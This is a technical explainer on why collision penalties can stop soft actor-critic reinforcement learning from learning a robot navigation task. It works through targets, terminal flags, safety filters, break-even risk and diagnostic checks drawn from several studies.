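# Why penalties on catastrophic states can stop off-policy reinforcement learning from learning the task

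## How soft actor-critic learns and where a penalty enters

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as the control program of a robot, improves its behaviour by trial and error. A designer writes a reward function that scores each step the agent takes, and a learning algorithm searches for behaviour with a high total score. Some states, such as a collision or a fall, are catastrophic, meaning that the designer wants the agent never to visit them. Designers commonly add a penalty, which is a negative reward for entering a catastrophic state or for each step spent in it. This takes one extra line in the reward function, but with some algorithms the agent finishes training without having learned either to do the task or to avoid catastrophic states reliably.

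Penalties on catastrophic states can stop soft actor-critic (SAC) from learning the task. Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, count SAC among the most widely adopted algorithms in the field. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Soft Actor-Critic*, where the aim was that an agent should "succeed at the task while acting as randomly as possible". Modern code mostly follows the same group's second paper, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), which removed a network the group had found unnecessary and automated the setting that had been hardest to choose by hand.

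### A robot, a goal and an obstacle

In *Guided by Guardrails* (Guerrier, Soma and colleagues, 2025), a small wheeled robot must drive to a goal in an arena with one obstacle. The state is what the agent observes at each moment, which here is the positions of the goal and the obstacle relative to the robot. The action is a turning rate between −0.7 and 0.7 radians per second. The agent chooses a new one every tenth of a second while the robot rolls forward at a constant 0.2 metres per second. The reward is +10 for reaching the goal, −10 for colliding and 0 otherwise. The episode ends when the robot reaches the goal or after 1,000 steps. A collision doesn't end the episode, so the simulated robot can drive on through the obstacle and receive the −10 again. This makes the −10 a continuing penalty. A terminal penalty would apply once and end the episode.

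At that speed and turning rate, the robot's tightest circle has a radius of about 29 centimetres, so when it is close in front of the obstacle and facing it, every steering command ends in a collision. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call such a state irrecoverable, meaning that it is not yet a violation but every sequence of actions from it leads to one.

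The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, the default of Haarnoja and colleagues, a goal reward of 10 that arrives in fifty steps is worth 10 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 6.05. If a straight path to the goal takes fifty steps but touches the obstacle, and a detour takes sixty, the detour's return is about 5.47, so the straight path has the higher return without a penalty. With a penalty, one step of contact at step ten subtracts about 9.04 from the straight path's return and leaves −2.99. The detour then has the higher return, as a designer intends when adding the penalty.

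The agent chooses actions according to a policy, π(a | s), which in SAC is a probability distribution over actions for each state. The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. If the agent knew the true Q-function, it could act well by preferring actions with high Q. It has to estimate the function from experience, and most of the SAC algorithm is designed to do this.

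### One update, in order

SAC maximises the expected sum of r + αH over time, where H is the entropy of the policy in the current state (how random its actions are) and α, the temperature, sets how much entropy counts relative to reward. SAC uses an actor network that outputs the policy and two critic networks that each estimate Q. It also keeps a slowly changing copy of each critic, called a target critic.

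After the robot acts, the program stores a transition (s, a, r, s′, d) in the replay buffer, where s is the state, a is the action, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and d is a flag that records whether the episode terminated. Haarnoja and colleagues used a buffer of one million transitions. The program stores any penalty with the transition, at the size the penalty had when the transition was recorded.

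Next the program draws a random batch of transitions from the buffer, 256 by default, so events that are rare in the buffer are also rare in the batches. If ten of the million stored transitions reach the goal, about one batch in 390 contains any of them.

For each transition in the batch the program computes a target, the value towards which the critics should move:

y = r + γ(1 − d)[min(Q̄₁(s′, a′), Q̄₂(s′, a′)) − α log π(a′ | s′)]

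Here Q̄₁ and Q̄₂ are the target critics, and a′ is a new action sampled from the current actor for the next state. The term −α log π is the entropy bonus, which is larger for actions the policy rarely takes. Only r comes from experience. The bracket is the critics' own estimate of the return from the next state onward. Training an estimate on another estimate in this way is called bootstrapping. It lets the critics learn about long-term return from a single stored step, but it also lets errors spread from one state's estimate to another's.

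For example, suppose the robot clips the obstacle, so r = −10, and is now past it with the goal ahead. The target critics estimate 5.0 and 4.2. With α = 0.2 and log π = −0.5, the bracketed term is 4.2 + 0.1 = 4.3, so y = −10 + 0.99 × 4.3, or about −5.74. Without the penalty, the target would be about +4.26.

The formula takes the minimum of two critics' estimates, a rule called clipped double Q-learning that Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger introduced in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018). An actor trained to choose actions with high Q tends to find those whose Q the critic has overestimated, and bootstrapping then carries the error back to earlier states. Taking the lower estimate limits this. It can also make estimates too low, but Fujimoto and colleagues accept this because the policy avoids actions with low estimates, so those errors tend not to spread.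 Kleuker and colleagues use the minimum for continuous actions and average the two critics' estimates for discrete ones.

The program then adjusts each critic to reduce the squared error (Q(s, a) − y)², averaged over the batch. The gradient for the critic's weights grows in proportion to the error, which is one way a large penalty can distort the estimates.

Now the actor moves. For states from the batch it proposes new actions, and the program changes its weights to reduce

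α log π(a | s) − min(Q₁(s, a), Q₂(s, a)).

Training shifts the actor towards actions with higher Q but discourages it from concentrating too narrowly on them. In each state, the target probability density is proportional to exp(Q/α), so at α = 0.2 an action whose Q is 1 higher than another's should receive about 148 times the density. The actor can only approximate this target, because its output is a bell curve squashed into the permitted range of actions.

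The temperature comes next. In the 2018 design the user sets a target entropy and the program minimises

J(α) = E[−α(log π(a | s) + H_target)],

which raises α when the policy is less random than the target and lowers it when the policy is more random. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that α is here a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that training adjusts to enforce a limit, in this case a minimum on entropy. The usual target is minus the number of action dimensions, so −1 for the robot. A negative entropy looks strange but is ordinary for continuous quantities: with turning rates rescaled to run from −1 to 1, it corresponds to spreading actions evenly over about 18% of the range. The limit applies to the average over states, and the policy can be decisive beside the obstacle and loose in open space. Starting values vary. Kleuker and colleagues begin at α = 0.2, while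 Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, begin at 1.0 and never let it fall below 0.0001.

Finally, each target critic moves 0.5% of the way towards its current critic. By default, the cycle repeats once for every step the robot takes.

### The terminal flag

When d = 1, the bracketed term drops out and the target is the reward alone. This is correct for the step that reaches the goal, because nothing follows it, and the target is 10. If the designer also ends episodes at collisions, the target for the clipped obstacle above falls from −5.74 to −10.

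The flag therefore adds a penalty of its own. In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) train a one-tenth-scale racing car that backs away from walls by itself and drives on. They call the flag's effect a "hidden collision penalty" because the target leaves out all the reward the car would have earned after recovering, even though the reward function doesn't include that loss. In the robot example, the hidden penalty is 4.26. If the estimate for the next state had been negative, dropping it would have made the collision look better.

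Setting the termination flag and resetting the robot are separate decisions. In the navigation method of *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026), the flag keeps rewards after a collision from counting towards the value of earlier states, even though the robot continues from where it stopped. Thomas and colleagues assign every catastrophic next state a fixed value of −C/(1 − γ) instead of zero. That value is the discounted sum of a penalty C at every step forever. For C = 10 and γ = 0.99, it is −1,000, a hundred times the penalty for one step.

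The flag must also stay off when an episode runs out of time. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard programming interface for learning environments, separates termination, which depends on the state, from truncation, which depends on a time limit. Only termination sets the future value to zero. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes confusing the two as a common mistake. This mistake would train the critics to assign zero future value when the robot is two centimetres from the goal at step 1,000.

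### Where the penalty acts

A penalty enters the calculation directly only through the reward r in the critics' target. Bootstrapping then carries it backwards. The step that hits the obstacle receives a lower target, and later updates lower the targets of the steps that lead there, until the approach also has low values. The designer intends this, because a robot that detects danger only at the moment of contact cannot turn in time.

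SAC updates the actor using the slope of the critics' Q estimate with respect to the action, rather than the reward itself, so a penalty affects the actor through a steep fall in Q on the side towards the obstacle. How strongly the actor responds depends on the temperature. Haarnoja and colleagues note that multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves the best policy unchanged in conventional reinforcement learning, whereas in SAC the temperature has to compensate. A penalty much larger than the goal reward therefore also alters the balance between reward and randomness. The temperature matters even after learning has succeeded. In a small grid world with a cliff, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, found that higher temperatures move the optimal policy further from the edge and lengthen its route to the target.

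The mix of data in the replay buffer changes too, more slowly. The actor collects the transitions from which the critics learn, so a penalty that changes where the robot drives also changes what later batches contain. In a buffer of one million transitions, a collision from the first minutes of training can be sampled for the next million steps, with its original penalty. A designer who changes the penalty midway has to recompute the stored rewards or, as Freitag and colleagues do, store each transition with both versions of the reward.

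### Off-policy and on-policy learning

SAC can use such old data because it is an off-policy algorithm. Kleuker and colleagues explain that the target works for a transition produced by any policy, since the current policy enters only at the next state, where it chooses the fresh action a′. On-policy algorithms, of which proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the best known, update a policy with data from that policy or a very recent version of it and then, as *FlashSAC* (2026) puts it, "discard experience generated by earlier policies". This is practical in a fast simulator but much less so on hardware. Haarnoja and colleagues used SAC to teach a four-legged robot to walk in about two hours of real-world training, some 160,000 steps. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends PPO where fresh experience is easy to collect and off-policy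 methods where it is not, but warns that stale data and repeated critic updates can introduce error. In the benchmark *RobustRLlib* (2026), off-policy methods generally scored higher on simulated locomotion, where reward arrives constantly, while on-policy methods did better on a maze in which the agent first has to discover the goal.

### The puzzle

In theory, a penalty should lower the return only of policies the designer wants to rule out. A robot that never touches the obstacle earns the same return whether the penalty is 10, 1,000 or absent. SAC's policies are deliberately random, however, and give every action some probability, so even a good one will occasionally hit something and incur the penalty. Massiani and colleagues prove that once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the most likely action of the optimal policy is still the same as under an outright ban on catastrophic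 states. This result is about the optimal policy, which training may never reach.

A penalty meant only to prevent bad behaviour can also keep the agent from learning anything useful. Guerrier and colleagues found that SAC's return in the obstacle task stayed near zero. Freitag and colleagues left the collision penalty out of a robot navigation task after it did not improve the final policies in tests.

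## Recognising the failure: near-zero return in an obstacle task

The robot task has only one obstacle, in a 1.5-metre arena. Guerrier and colleagues trained SAC on it for each of ten random seeds. Each run lasted five million steps of a tenth of a second, or about 139 hours of driving. An agent that had learned the task would collect close to +10 in every episode, but SAC's return stayed near zero.

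Guerrier and colleagues deliberately chose the continuing penalty over the more common terminal penalty, which they argue leaves out harm that builds up over time, such as the damage a robot suffers while it stays in contact with an obstacle. Repeating the −10 at every step of contact represents that damage, but it also makes the total penalty for a collision far larger than the single −10 in the reward function.

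### What one crossing costs

The robot covers 0.02 metres per step. If a collision occurs whenever the robot and the obstacle overlap, the robot is in collision whenever its centre is inside a disc about 0.8 metres across. Driving straight through the middle then takes about 40 steps and incurs a total penalty of 400, so the agent has to reach the goal forty times to make up for it. With γ = 0.99, the discounted penalty at the moment of first contact is 10 × (1 − 0.99⁴⁰)/(1 − 0.99), or about 331.

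Even a straight path that cuts only one centimetre into the edge of the disc spends about nine steps inside it and receives a total penalty of −90. The robot's tightest circle, 29 centimetres in radius, fits inside the disc, so a robot that enters and holds its steering at the limit could keep circling there until the episode ends. A terminal penalty of 10 would reduce the return by 10 in each case, plus whatever later reward the termination cuts off.

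A return of zero is harder to get than it sounds, because this robot cannot stop. In 1,000 steps it drives 20 metres, more than thirteen times the size of the arena. To score zero in an episode, it has to keep moving for 100 seconds without touching the goal or the obstacle. It can do this by circling in free space, where the tightest circle takes about 90 steps per lap. It can also leave the arena, which doesn't end the episode or carry a penalty.

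Both are poor solutions, since a detour around the obstacle would earn +10, but they score much better than clumsy attempts at the task. Suppose a half-trained agent that heads for the goal reaches it in 30% of episodes and drives through the middle of the obstacle in 5%, with no reward in the rest. Its average return is 0.3 × 10 − 0.05 × 400 = −17. Circling scores 17 points more, even though the agent is six times as likely to reach the goal as to collide.

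### Training with a safety filter

Guerrier and colleagues tried three remedies, all using a safety filter, a controller that replaces actions it classifies as dangerous. The filter is given the obstacle's position and a simple model of how the robot moves. At each step, it checks whether the proposed turning rate would bring the robot too close to the obstacle. If so, it substitutes a turning rate that keeps the robot clear. Otherwise, it leaves the agent's action unchanged. The filter is based on a control barrier function, one of the methods for keeping an agent out of catastrophic states during training.

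In one variant the filter ran throughout training. In another the agent drove without the filter but received an imitation reward, an extra term meant to favour actions like those the filter would have chosen. The last variant started with the filter and gradually withdrew it. The tests covered each variant with the filter on and off, which separates what the agent has learned from the filter's effect.

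Both agents that trained under the filter's interventions learned to solve the task, but the agent with the imitation reward did not. Guerrier and colleagues group it with plain SAC as a case in which repeated negative rewards obstructed learning. Switching the filter on at test time can do little to help either of these two agents, because the filter corrects steering near the obstacle but has no information about the goal. A robot that circles in free space will keep circling.

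The agent with the decaying filter first learned to reach the goal while the filter kept it safe. Towards the end of training it also learned to avoid the obstacle, and the share of steps on which the filter intervened fell almost to zero. After five million steps the learned value function was negative in the region of the obstacle. The agent could also recover from a collision by driving out of the obstacle and on to the goal, which Guerrier and colleagues attribute to its gradual exposure to the catastrophic region. On a real four-wheeled robot its paths closely matched the simulated ones, even though the filter used a much simplified model of the robot.

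If a safety filter is always on during training, the robot never enters the obstacle, so the replay buffer holds no transition with a reward of −10 and the critics have no data to teach them that entering the obstacle is penalised. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, measured the effect in a different task, in which three simulated robots cross an arena with four obstacles. They trained SAC with a filter always on, then removed the filter and ran 100 test episodes for each of three seeds. The robots always reached their goals, but at least one collision occurred in 98.3% of the episodes.

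Gadipudi and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that the buffer lacks the near-collision states that the robots enter once the filter is removed. The second is action aliasing. The filter turns many unsafe proposals into the same safe action, so a proposal to drive at a wall leads to the same next state and reward as a proposal to turn away. A critic that learns from the proposed actions then gives the unsafe proposal the high value of the safe action that replaced it.

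On-policy training shows a similar dependence on the filter. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained PPO to steer a simulated point-like robot past obstacles and tested it in 1,000 random layouts. The agent succeeded in 98.8% of them with the filter on in both training and testing. Removing the filter for testing cut success to 38.7%, below the 51.4% of an agent trained and tested without one. A high score with the filter on is therefore weak evidence that the agent has learned to avoid obstacles.

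### What the obstacle experiment leaves open

Guerrier and colleagues attribute plain SAC's failure to the negative values that accumulate in the unsafe zone and act as a barrier to learning. The penalty an agent accumulates while crossing the zone makes this plausible, but their comparisons don't isolate this cause. The May 2025 preprint has no SAC run without the penalty, no run in which a collision ends the episode, and no runs that vary the size of the penalty. Without a penalty-free run, they can't rule out the goal reward as a cause. The agent receives this reward only on contact with the goal, and it can fail to learn from such a rare reward with or without a penalty.

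With a filter, SAC can find the goal and learn from the +10 within five million steps, so the rare reward alone doesn't make the task impossible. But the filter removes nearly all the −10 rewards from the buffer and also changes where the robot drives, because it deflects every approach to the obstacle and sends the robot on through free space. Either change could make the goal easier to learn, and only a run with neither the penalty nor the filter would separate their effects.

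The failure of the imitation reward is even harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues used a comparable reward, which penalised actions that broke the filter's safety condition and actions far from the filter's correction. An agent trained with it and no filter succeeded in 91.9% of layouts. However, they used PPO, and their robot also earned a reward at every step for getting closer to the goal. Their result shows that rewarding agreement with a filter can work, but not that it would have worked with SAC and a reward given only at the goal.

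The imitation reward itself may also contain an error. As printed in the preprint, its sign would favour actions unlike the filter's. The preprint also appears to misstate the weight of the decaying filter, setting it to 0 at the start of training, although a filter that fades out has to begin at full strength. This second error is probably confined to the text, since the filter's interventions did decline as training went on. The results don't allow a similar check on the sign, and if the code contains the same error, it could explain the variant's failure. Guerrier and colleagues' project page, where one might look for the code, still contains placeholder text and adds no results to the preprint.

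A continuing penalty does not always prevent learning. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars that it could not observe. Hitting a pillar incurred a penalty but did not end the episode. With no reward for keeping its distance, the arm still learned to reach its targets, passing the pillars with a clearance of 9.6 millimetres. Hao used PPO for the main experiments, with a reward that reflected the distance to the target at every step. In the obstacle task, SAC had no such guidance until it happened to touch the goal. The more likely cause of the failure is therefore the combination of a repeated penalty with a rare goal reward, although the two experiments also differ in robot and algorithm.

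### Splitting the return into outcomes

When the return curve stays flat near zero, it helps to look at individual episodes first, because an agent can average zero even when it often succeeds. With a terminal penalty, an agent that reaches the goal in half its episodes (+10) and collides in the other half (−10) averages zero. With a continuing penalty, one bad episode can cancel many successes. If 40 out of 100 episodes reach the goal, one runs through the middle of the obstacle (−400), and the rest return zero, the average is (400 − 400)/100 = 0. That agent has learned a good part of the task and needs a different remedy from one that circles.

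*Reinforcement Learning based Voice Interaction to Clear Path for Robots* (2022) reports the rates that separate these cases. Its robot has to enter an elevator, and each of 1,000 test episodes counts as a success, a collision or a timeout. The paper also reports the average return as an overall score, but the rates are more useful for diagnosis because, unlike the return, they don't depend on the size of the penalty.

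The three rates sum to 1 only if a collision ends the episode. Where the robot can drive on, the same episode may contain both a collision and a goal, as nearly all of them did for the agents in the experiment of Gadipudi and colleagues after the filter came off. In that case it is better to count four outcomes: goal without contact, goal after contact, contact without goal, and neither. The program should also log the number of steps in contact, since a graze and a full crossing differ by hundreds of points. For the wheeled robot,

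average return = 10 × (goal rate − average contact steps per episode).

If the logged return does not match this formula, the reward code has a mistake worth fixing before further training.

Episodes that end in neither a goal nor a collision should be divided further. *ScanDreamer* (2026), which concerns a flying robot, counts a timeout within two metres of the goal separately, as a "near-goal stall". This separates a drone that has learned to navigate but not to finish from one that never leaves the start and has learned neither. *ScanDreamer* applies the distinction only to timeouts, but the same measurement works for the wheeled robot. Its closest distance to the goal in each episode, together with the share of steps it spent outside the arena, will distinguish circling from wandering off.

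Some contact may come from SAC's randomness alone, so the test should also run the policy with its mean action, as *ScanDreamer* does for most of its policies. The test should also keep the rates separate for each seed. If one seed out of ten learns the task perfectly and nine circle, the average return is 1, which looks like a uniform failure. Recording the rates throughout training also helps. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* compares training methods by the steps at which the success rate first passes 50%, 70% and 80%, and these steps also show whether an agent never learned the task or learned it and then lost the ability.

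Before attributing the failure to the learning algorithm, the designer should also check that completing the task earns more reward than doing nothing. The quickest way is to drive a good path with a hand-written controller and add up its reward. In the obstacle task, a clean detour earns +10 and circling earns 0, so an agent that circles has failed to find the better policy. If the hand-driven path scored below zero, staying away would be the better choice, and the problem would be in the reward function.

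### Training again with the penalty off

The obstacle experiment did not include a run with the penalty set to zero and everything else unchanged, and that is the most useful one to do. Training needs to restart with new networks and an empty replay buffer, because an old buffer would bring back the old penalties. The run belongs in a simulator, since the agent would have no reason to avoid collisions. Both settings need several seeds, because a single pair of runs could differ by luck.

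The comparison should use the goal rate, because the returns of the two runs come from different reward functions. The run without the penalty will have the higher return even if the agent drives the same way in both.

If the goal rate rises clearly, the penalty was part of the problem. It might have driven the agent away from the goal before the agent had learned to reach it, or it might have made the critics' estimates inaccurate, and these need separate checks. If the goal rate stays near zero, the agent cannot learn the task even without a collision penalty. The usual causes are a goal reward that the agent almost never encounters, an observation that leaves out something the agent needs, or a bug. Changing the penalty will not help until the designer has fixed the cause.

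If a collision sets the terminal flag, ending the episode still acts as a hidden penalty even when the explicit collision penalty is zero. A clean comparison therefore needs a second run that keeps the explicit penalty at zero and also lets the episode continue after a collision. If only this second run succeeds, termination was preventing the agent from learning the task. The later sections on what happens after a collision and when the penalty takes effect cover other reports of agents that stopped learning.

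Gadipudi and colleagues provide something close to a penalty-off test for SAC. They compared their multi-robot SAC with a baseline that had the same filter and differed only in its reward, which added Yang and colleagues' penalties for unsafe proposals and interventions by the filter. With three robots and four obstacles, and robots that sensed only their surroundings and controlled their acceleration, adding the penalties reduced the share of goals reached from 100% to 11.4%. The share of episodes with collisions also fell, from 98.3% to 44%. With a single robot among four obstacles, the agent trained with the penalties still reached 99% of its goals.

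Gadipudi and colleagues explain that the added terms penalise any approach to an obstacle or another robot, and in a crowded crossing every route involves such an approach. This is strong evidence that a safety penalty can keep SAC from doing a task it otherwise learns, but the failure may not be the same as in the obstacle task. If every route is penalised heavily enough, staying put earns the highest return, and the agent has correctly optimised a reward that doesn't match the intended task. Comparing the return of a hand-driven path with that of staying put would show which failure it is.

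The test can also show that the penalty is not the problem. *Learning to Play Piano in the Real World* (2025) compares training a robot hand with and without a penalty for collisions between its fingers and the piano. With the penalty, performance rose quickly and then levelled off. Without it, performance rose more slowly, because the simulated hand spent a long time exploiting the soft-body physics by pushing its fingertips into the piano. Both versions ended up with the same strategy. Removing the penalty would have been the wrong fix here, because it sped up learning by discouraging this exploit.

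### Mapping the critics' values

The last check maps the critics' learned value estimates over the arena. It places the simulated robot at each point of a grid, computes the actor's mean action there, and records the lower of the two critics' estimates for that action. It repeats this for several headings, because the same position can be safe or irrecoverable depending on which way the robot faces. The grid should extend beyond the edge of the arena if the robot can leave it.

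A good map for the wheeled robot is easy to work out. Ignoring the randomness bonus, a state ten steps from the goal on a clear path should have a value of about 9.0, and states further away should have lower values. Values should drop sharply inside the obstacle, to around −331 at the near edge for a robot about to cross the middle. They should also be negative just in front of the obstacle, where a collision is already unavoidable, but positive again a short distance to the side. If values don't rise towards the goal, the critics have not learned that reaching it is worth anything. If negative values spread over open ground or cover the goal itself, the penalty is lowering the values of states it shouldn't affect.

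The randomness bonus can shift the whole map, and it is often negative because the usual target entropy is negative. With a target of −1 and a temperature of 0.2, a policy at the target receives an average bonus of −0.2 per step. For a robot that circles indefinitely without colliding, this adds up to −0.2 × 0.99/(1 − 0.99), or about −20, which is twice the size of the goal reward. At a temperature of 0.01, the total is only about −1. Differences between places on the map are therefore more informative than the absolute values, and the map's record should include the temperature at the time.

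A plot of where the robot has been is also useful, because the critics return a value for every point, including points that appear nowhere in the buffer, where the value is a guess extrapolated from other points. A missing peak around the goal suggests that the critics have failed to learn the goal's value if the robot has reached it thousands of times, but only that they lack data if the robot has never been there.

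The table sets out how the three checks combine for the cases in this section.

| What has happened | Test episodes | Training with the penalty off | Value map |
|---|---|---|---|
| The penalty has stopped the agent from learning the task | Nearly all timeouts, with few goals and little contact | Goal rate rises clearly | Low at the obstacle and sometimes far around it; weak or no peak at the goal |
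| The agent cannot learn the task even without a penalty | Few or no goals; timeouts or contact | Goal rate stays near zero | No peak at the goal |
| Goals and collisions cancel out | Many goals, plus contact in some episodes | Goal rate stays similar or rises a little | Peak at the goal; low values at the obstacle, often with a blurred edge |
| The agent relies on a filter | Many goals; frequent contact once the filter is off | Little change, because the agent rarely met the penalty | Peak at the goal; no low values at the obstacle |

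## Checking whether the agent has stopped approaching the goal

A penalty can drive an agent away from the goal before the agent has reached it often enough to learn its value. The agent then gathers almost no experience of the goal, so nothing new in the replay buffer corrects the mistake. This is an exploration problem. The critics may estimate values quite accurately from the data they have, but those data leave out the part of the task that gives reward.

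### How avoidance takes over

In the obstacle task, the fault would begin with the robot's first steering commands, which are almost random. At ten commands a second, left and right turns largely cancel out, so the robot drives in a nearly straight line, leaves the arena within about 100 steps and usually spends the other 900 steps of the episode outside. Each episode gives it roughly one pass through the arena.

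Guerrier and colleagues gave the robot and the obstacle a radius of 20 centimetres each and the goal a radius of 5 centimetres. From 78 centimetres away, the average distance between two random points in the arena, a robot driving straight in a random direction hits the obstacle about 17% of the time. It reaches the goal about 10% of the time if touching it is enough, and 2% if the robot's centre has to enter it. Collisions also produce far more data, because a random path through the obstacle lasts about 31 steps, each with a reward of −10, whereas reaching the goal ends the episode after a single +10. The buffer therefore gains roughly 50 to 250 collision transitions for every goal transition.

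An average batch of 256 would contain one or two collisions, but only one batch in 40 to one in 200 would contain a goal. The critics therefore learn the penalty first, and the actor follows their estimates and steers away from the obstacle. Neural networks tend to give similar estimates for similar positions, so the actor may also avoid the ground nearby, which in such a small arena can easily include the goal. Goal transitions then become even rarer. After a million steps, a buffer of the default size has overwritten the goal transitions from the random phase, and the agent avoids everything. This policy is a local optimum because small changes to it lower the return, although a very different policy, a clean detour, would get +10.

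Guerrier and colleagues' results only partly fit this account. They didn't report how often plain SAC reached the goal during training. When they tested it without the filter, its return was negative, so it hadn't learned to avoid the obstacle reliably. They also moved the start, goal and obstacle to new random positions in every episode. In many of these layouts the obstacle is not in the way, so it isn't obvious why the penalty would have kept the agent from learning at least those. Counting goal visits during training would help settle this.

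Penalties can also help exploration. In *Learning Force Control for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks with Rigid Position-controlled Robots* (2020), an episode ended early if the robot broke a safety limit, for example by colliding with something. With a penalty for such violations, one controller reached rewards of +100 by about 12,000 steps, compared with up to 20,000 without it. Some agents trained without the penalty kept colliding and ending their episodes early. Avoiding collisions gave the arm more time to find out how to do the task.

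### The break-even risk

Whether approaching the goal pays depends on how often an attempt goes wrong. Suppose each attempt either succeeds and earns R, or ends in a collision with a total cost of C, and the probability of a collision is p. The attempt beats a return of zero only if

(1 − p)R − pC > 0, that is, p < R/(R + C).

For a goal reward of 10 and the crossing penalty of 400 worked out earlier, the risk limit is 10/410, or about 2.4%. The table compares this with the limits for smaller collision penalties. The last column shows the risk per step when the same total risk is spread evenly over 20 steps near the obstacle.

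| Total cost of a collision | Break-even risk per attempt | Break-even risk per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (terminal penalty) | 50% | 3.4% |
| 90 (one-centimetre graze) | 10% | 0.53% |
| 400 (crossing through the middle) | 2.4% | 0.12% |

If each step carries an independent 1% chance of a collision, the risk over 20 steps is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. That risk would be acceptable with a terminal penalty of 10 but far too high with a continuing one.

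An agent early in training faces an even stricter limit, because many of its attempts don't reach the goal. If only 30% do, the expected reward is 3 and the risk of a crossing must stay below 3/400, or 0.75%. Approaching the goal is worthwhile only once the agent can steer accurately near the obstacle, but it can only practise this by approaching.

Agents that are able to stop moving often do so, a failure known as freezing. Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds*, trained 50 simulated pedestrians to walk through the crossing of two corridors. With a collision penalty of 20, most of them stood still, even though they were also rewarded for progress towards their destinations. The frozen crowd used less energy than any other in the comparison, so ranking the policies by energy alone would have put the failed one first. In other runs, one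 group walked efficiently to its destination while the other stayed put, and the success rate levelled off at 50%. The study used PPO, which has no replay buffer of old collisions, so freezing is not limited to off-policy learning.

Whether an agent stops approaching the goal also depends on the shape of the route. *Imagined Potential Games* (2024) reports that a high collision penalty makes agents avoid an enlarged region around each obstacle. This adds a short detour in open space, but in a narrow hallway the regions cover the whole passage, so an agent whose goal is at the far end never enters.

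### Why SAC's own randomness matters

A standard exercise called cliff walking shows how an agent's randomness can change the route it learns. The agent has to cross a grid, and the shortest route runs along the edge of a cliff. Every move gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. The agent takes a random move 10% of the time. Q-learning, an off-policy algorithm, computes each target from the best next action, ignoring the random moves. It learns the route along the edge and sometimes falls off. SARSA, an on-policy algorithm, computes its targets from the actions the agent actually takes, including the random ones. It learns a longer route away from the edge and collects more reward during training. If the share of random moves gradually shrinks to zero, both algorithms eventually learn the shortest route.

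SAC is off-policy, but it resembles SARSA in that its targets use an action sampled from the current actor. The critics therefore estimate a route's value when that noisy actor drives it. A narrow gap has a low value while the actor steers erratically, even if a steadier policy could pass through it safely every time.

How much this matters depends on the robot. With uniformly random steering and no correction, the wheeled robot would drift about 16 centimetres sideways over a metre of driving, compared with about 3 centimetres when its steering noise is at the usual target entropy. The smaller drift would let it pass the obstacle with a modest margin, so in this task the noise should do most of its harm early in training. For a robot that one bad action can tip over, the noise could still do serious harm later in training.

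An agent can be cautious around a cliff without learning more slowly. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) tested G-learning, an off-policy method that also evaluates a partly random policy, on a cliff-walking task. G-learning avoided the cliff even better than a variant of SARSA, because the policy it evaluates stays far from the edge early in training. It also converged to the correct values faster than that variant and Q-learning.

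Massiani and colleagues explain why SAC's entropy bonus has this effect. In open ground, an agent in their grid world can choose among four moves, but beside the cliff only three are safe. The highest possible entropy of a safe policy is therefore ln 4, or 1.39, in open ground and ln 3, or 1.10, beside the cliff. At temperature α, the agent can lose up to 0.29α of entropy bonus for each step it takes beside the cliff. At α = 4, one of the temperatures they used, this is about 1.15, more than the agent loses by making an extra move. The effect spreads outwards, because a cell one step further away borders a cell that the agent tends to avoid, and this pushes the agent's path away from the cliff.

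The repulsion occurs even if a fence makes falling impossible. Replacing the fence with a penalty gives a similar result. Massiani and colleagues show that no finite penalty reproduces the fenced problem exactly, because SAC's optimal policy always gives the fatal move some probability. A large enough penalty can make the two problems as close as the designer likes, but a higher temperature requires a larger penalty.

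### When keeping clear becomes failure

Massiani and colleagues regard the repulsion as a benefit because an agent that stays away from catastrophic states can survive disturbances it did not encounter in training. To test this, they trained SAC at fixed temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0, with 25 random seeds for each, and then added random noise to the trained policies' actions.

In the pendulum task, the reward favoured a lean of 40 degrees, which the motor was too weak to hold. Passing 90 degrees incurred a penalty of 90 and ended the episode. At higher temperatures, the pendulum settled closer to upright, which lowered its return but made it much harder to knock over. With noise of up to half the maximum torque, policies trained at a temperature of 0.1 avoided failure in 16% of test episodes, and those trained at 0.5 did so in all of them.

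The other task used a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for hopping forward and for staying upright. With noise of up to half the maximum torque, the share of episodes without a fall rose from 31% at a temperature of 0.1 to 92% at 0.8. But the robot hopped more slowly, and at high temperatures, with some seeds, it stood still and collected only the reward for staying upright. Massiani and colleagues call standing still arguably the most robust behaviour, but warn that high temperatures can prevent an agent from completing its task. More randomness did not always make the robot safer. At a temperature of 1.0, it fell in 11% of episodes even without noise, and the results varied widely between seeds.

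The repulsion is useful as long as the agent still reaches the goal by a wider route. But if every route passes through a tight or risky place, a high enough temperature makes staying away the optimal policy. More exploration can't help then, because the agent has already found the best policy for its objective. The designer has to lower the temperature or change the reward. An agent in a local optimum, by contrast, could earn more under its current objective and needs experience of the goal.

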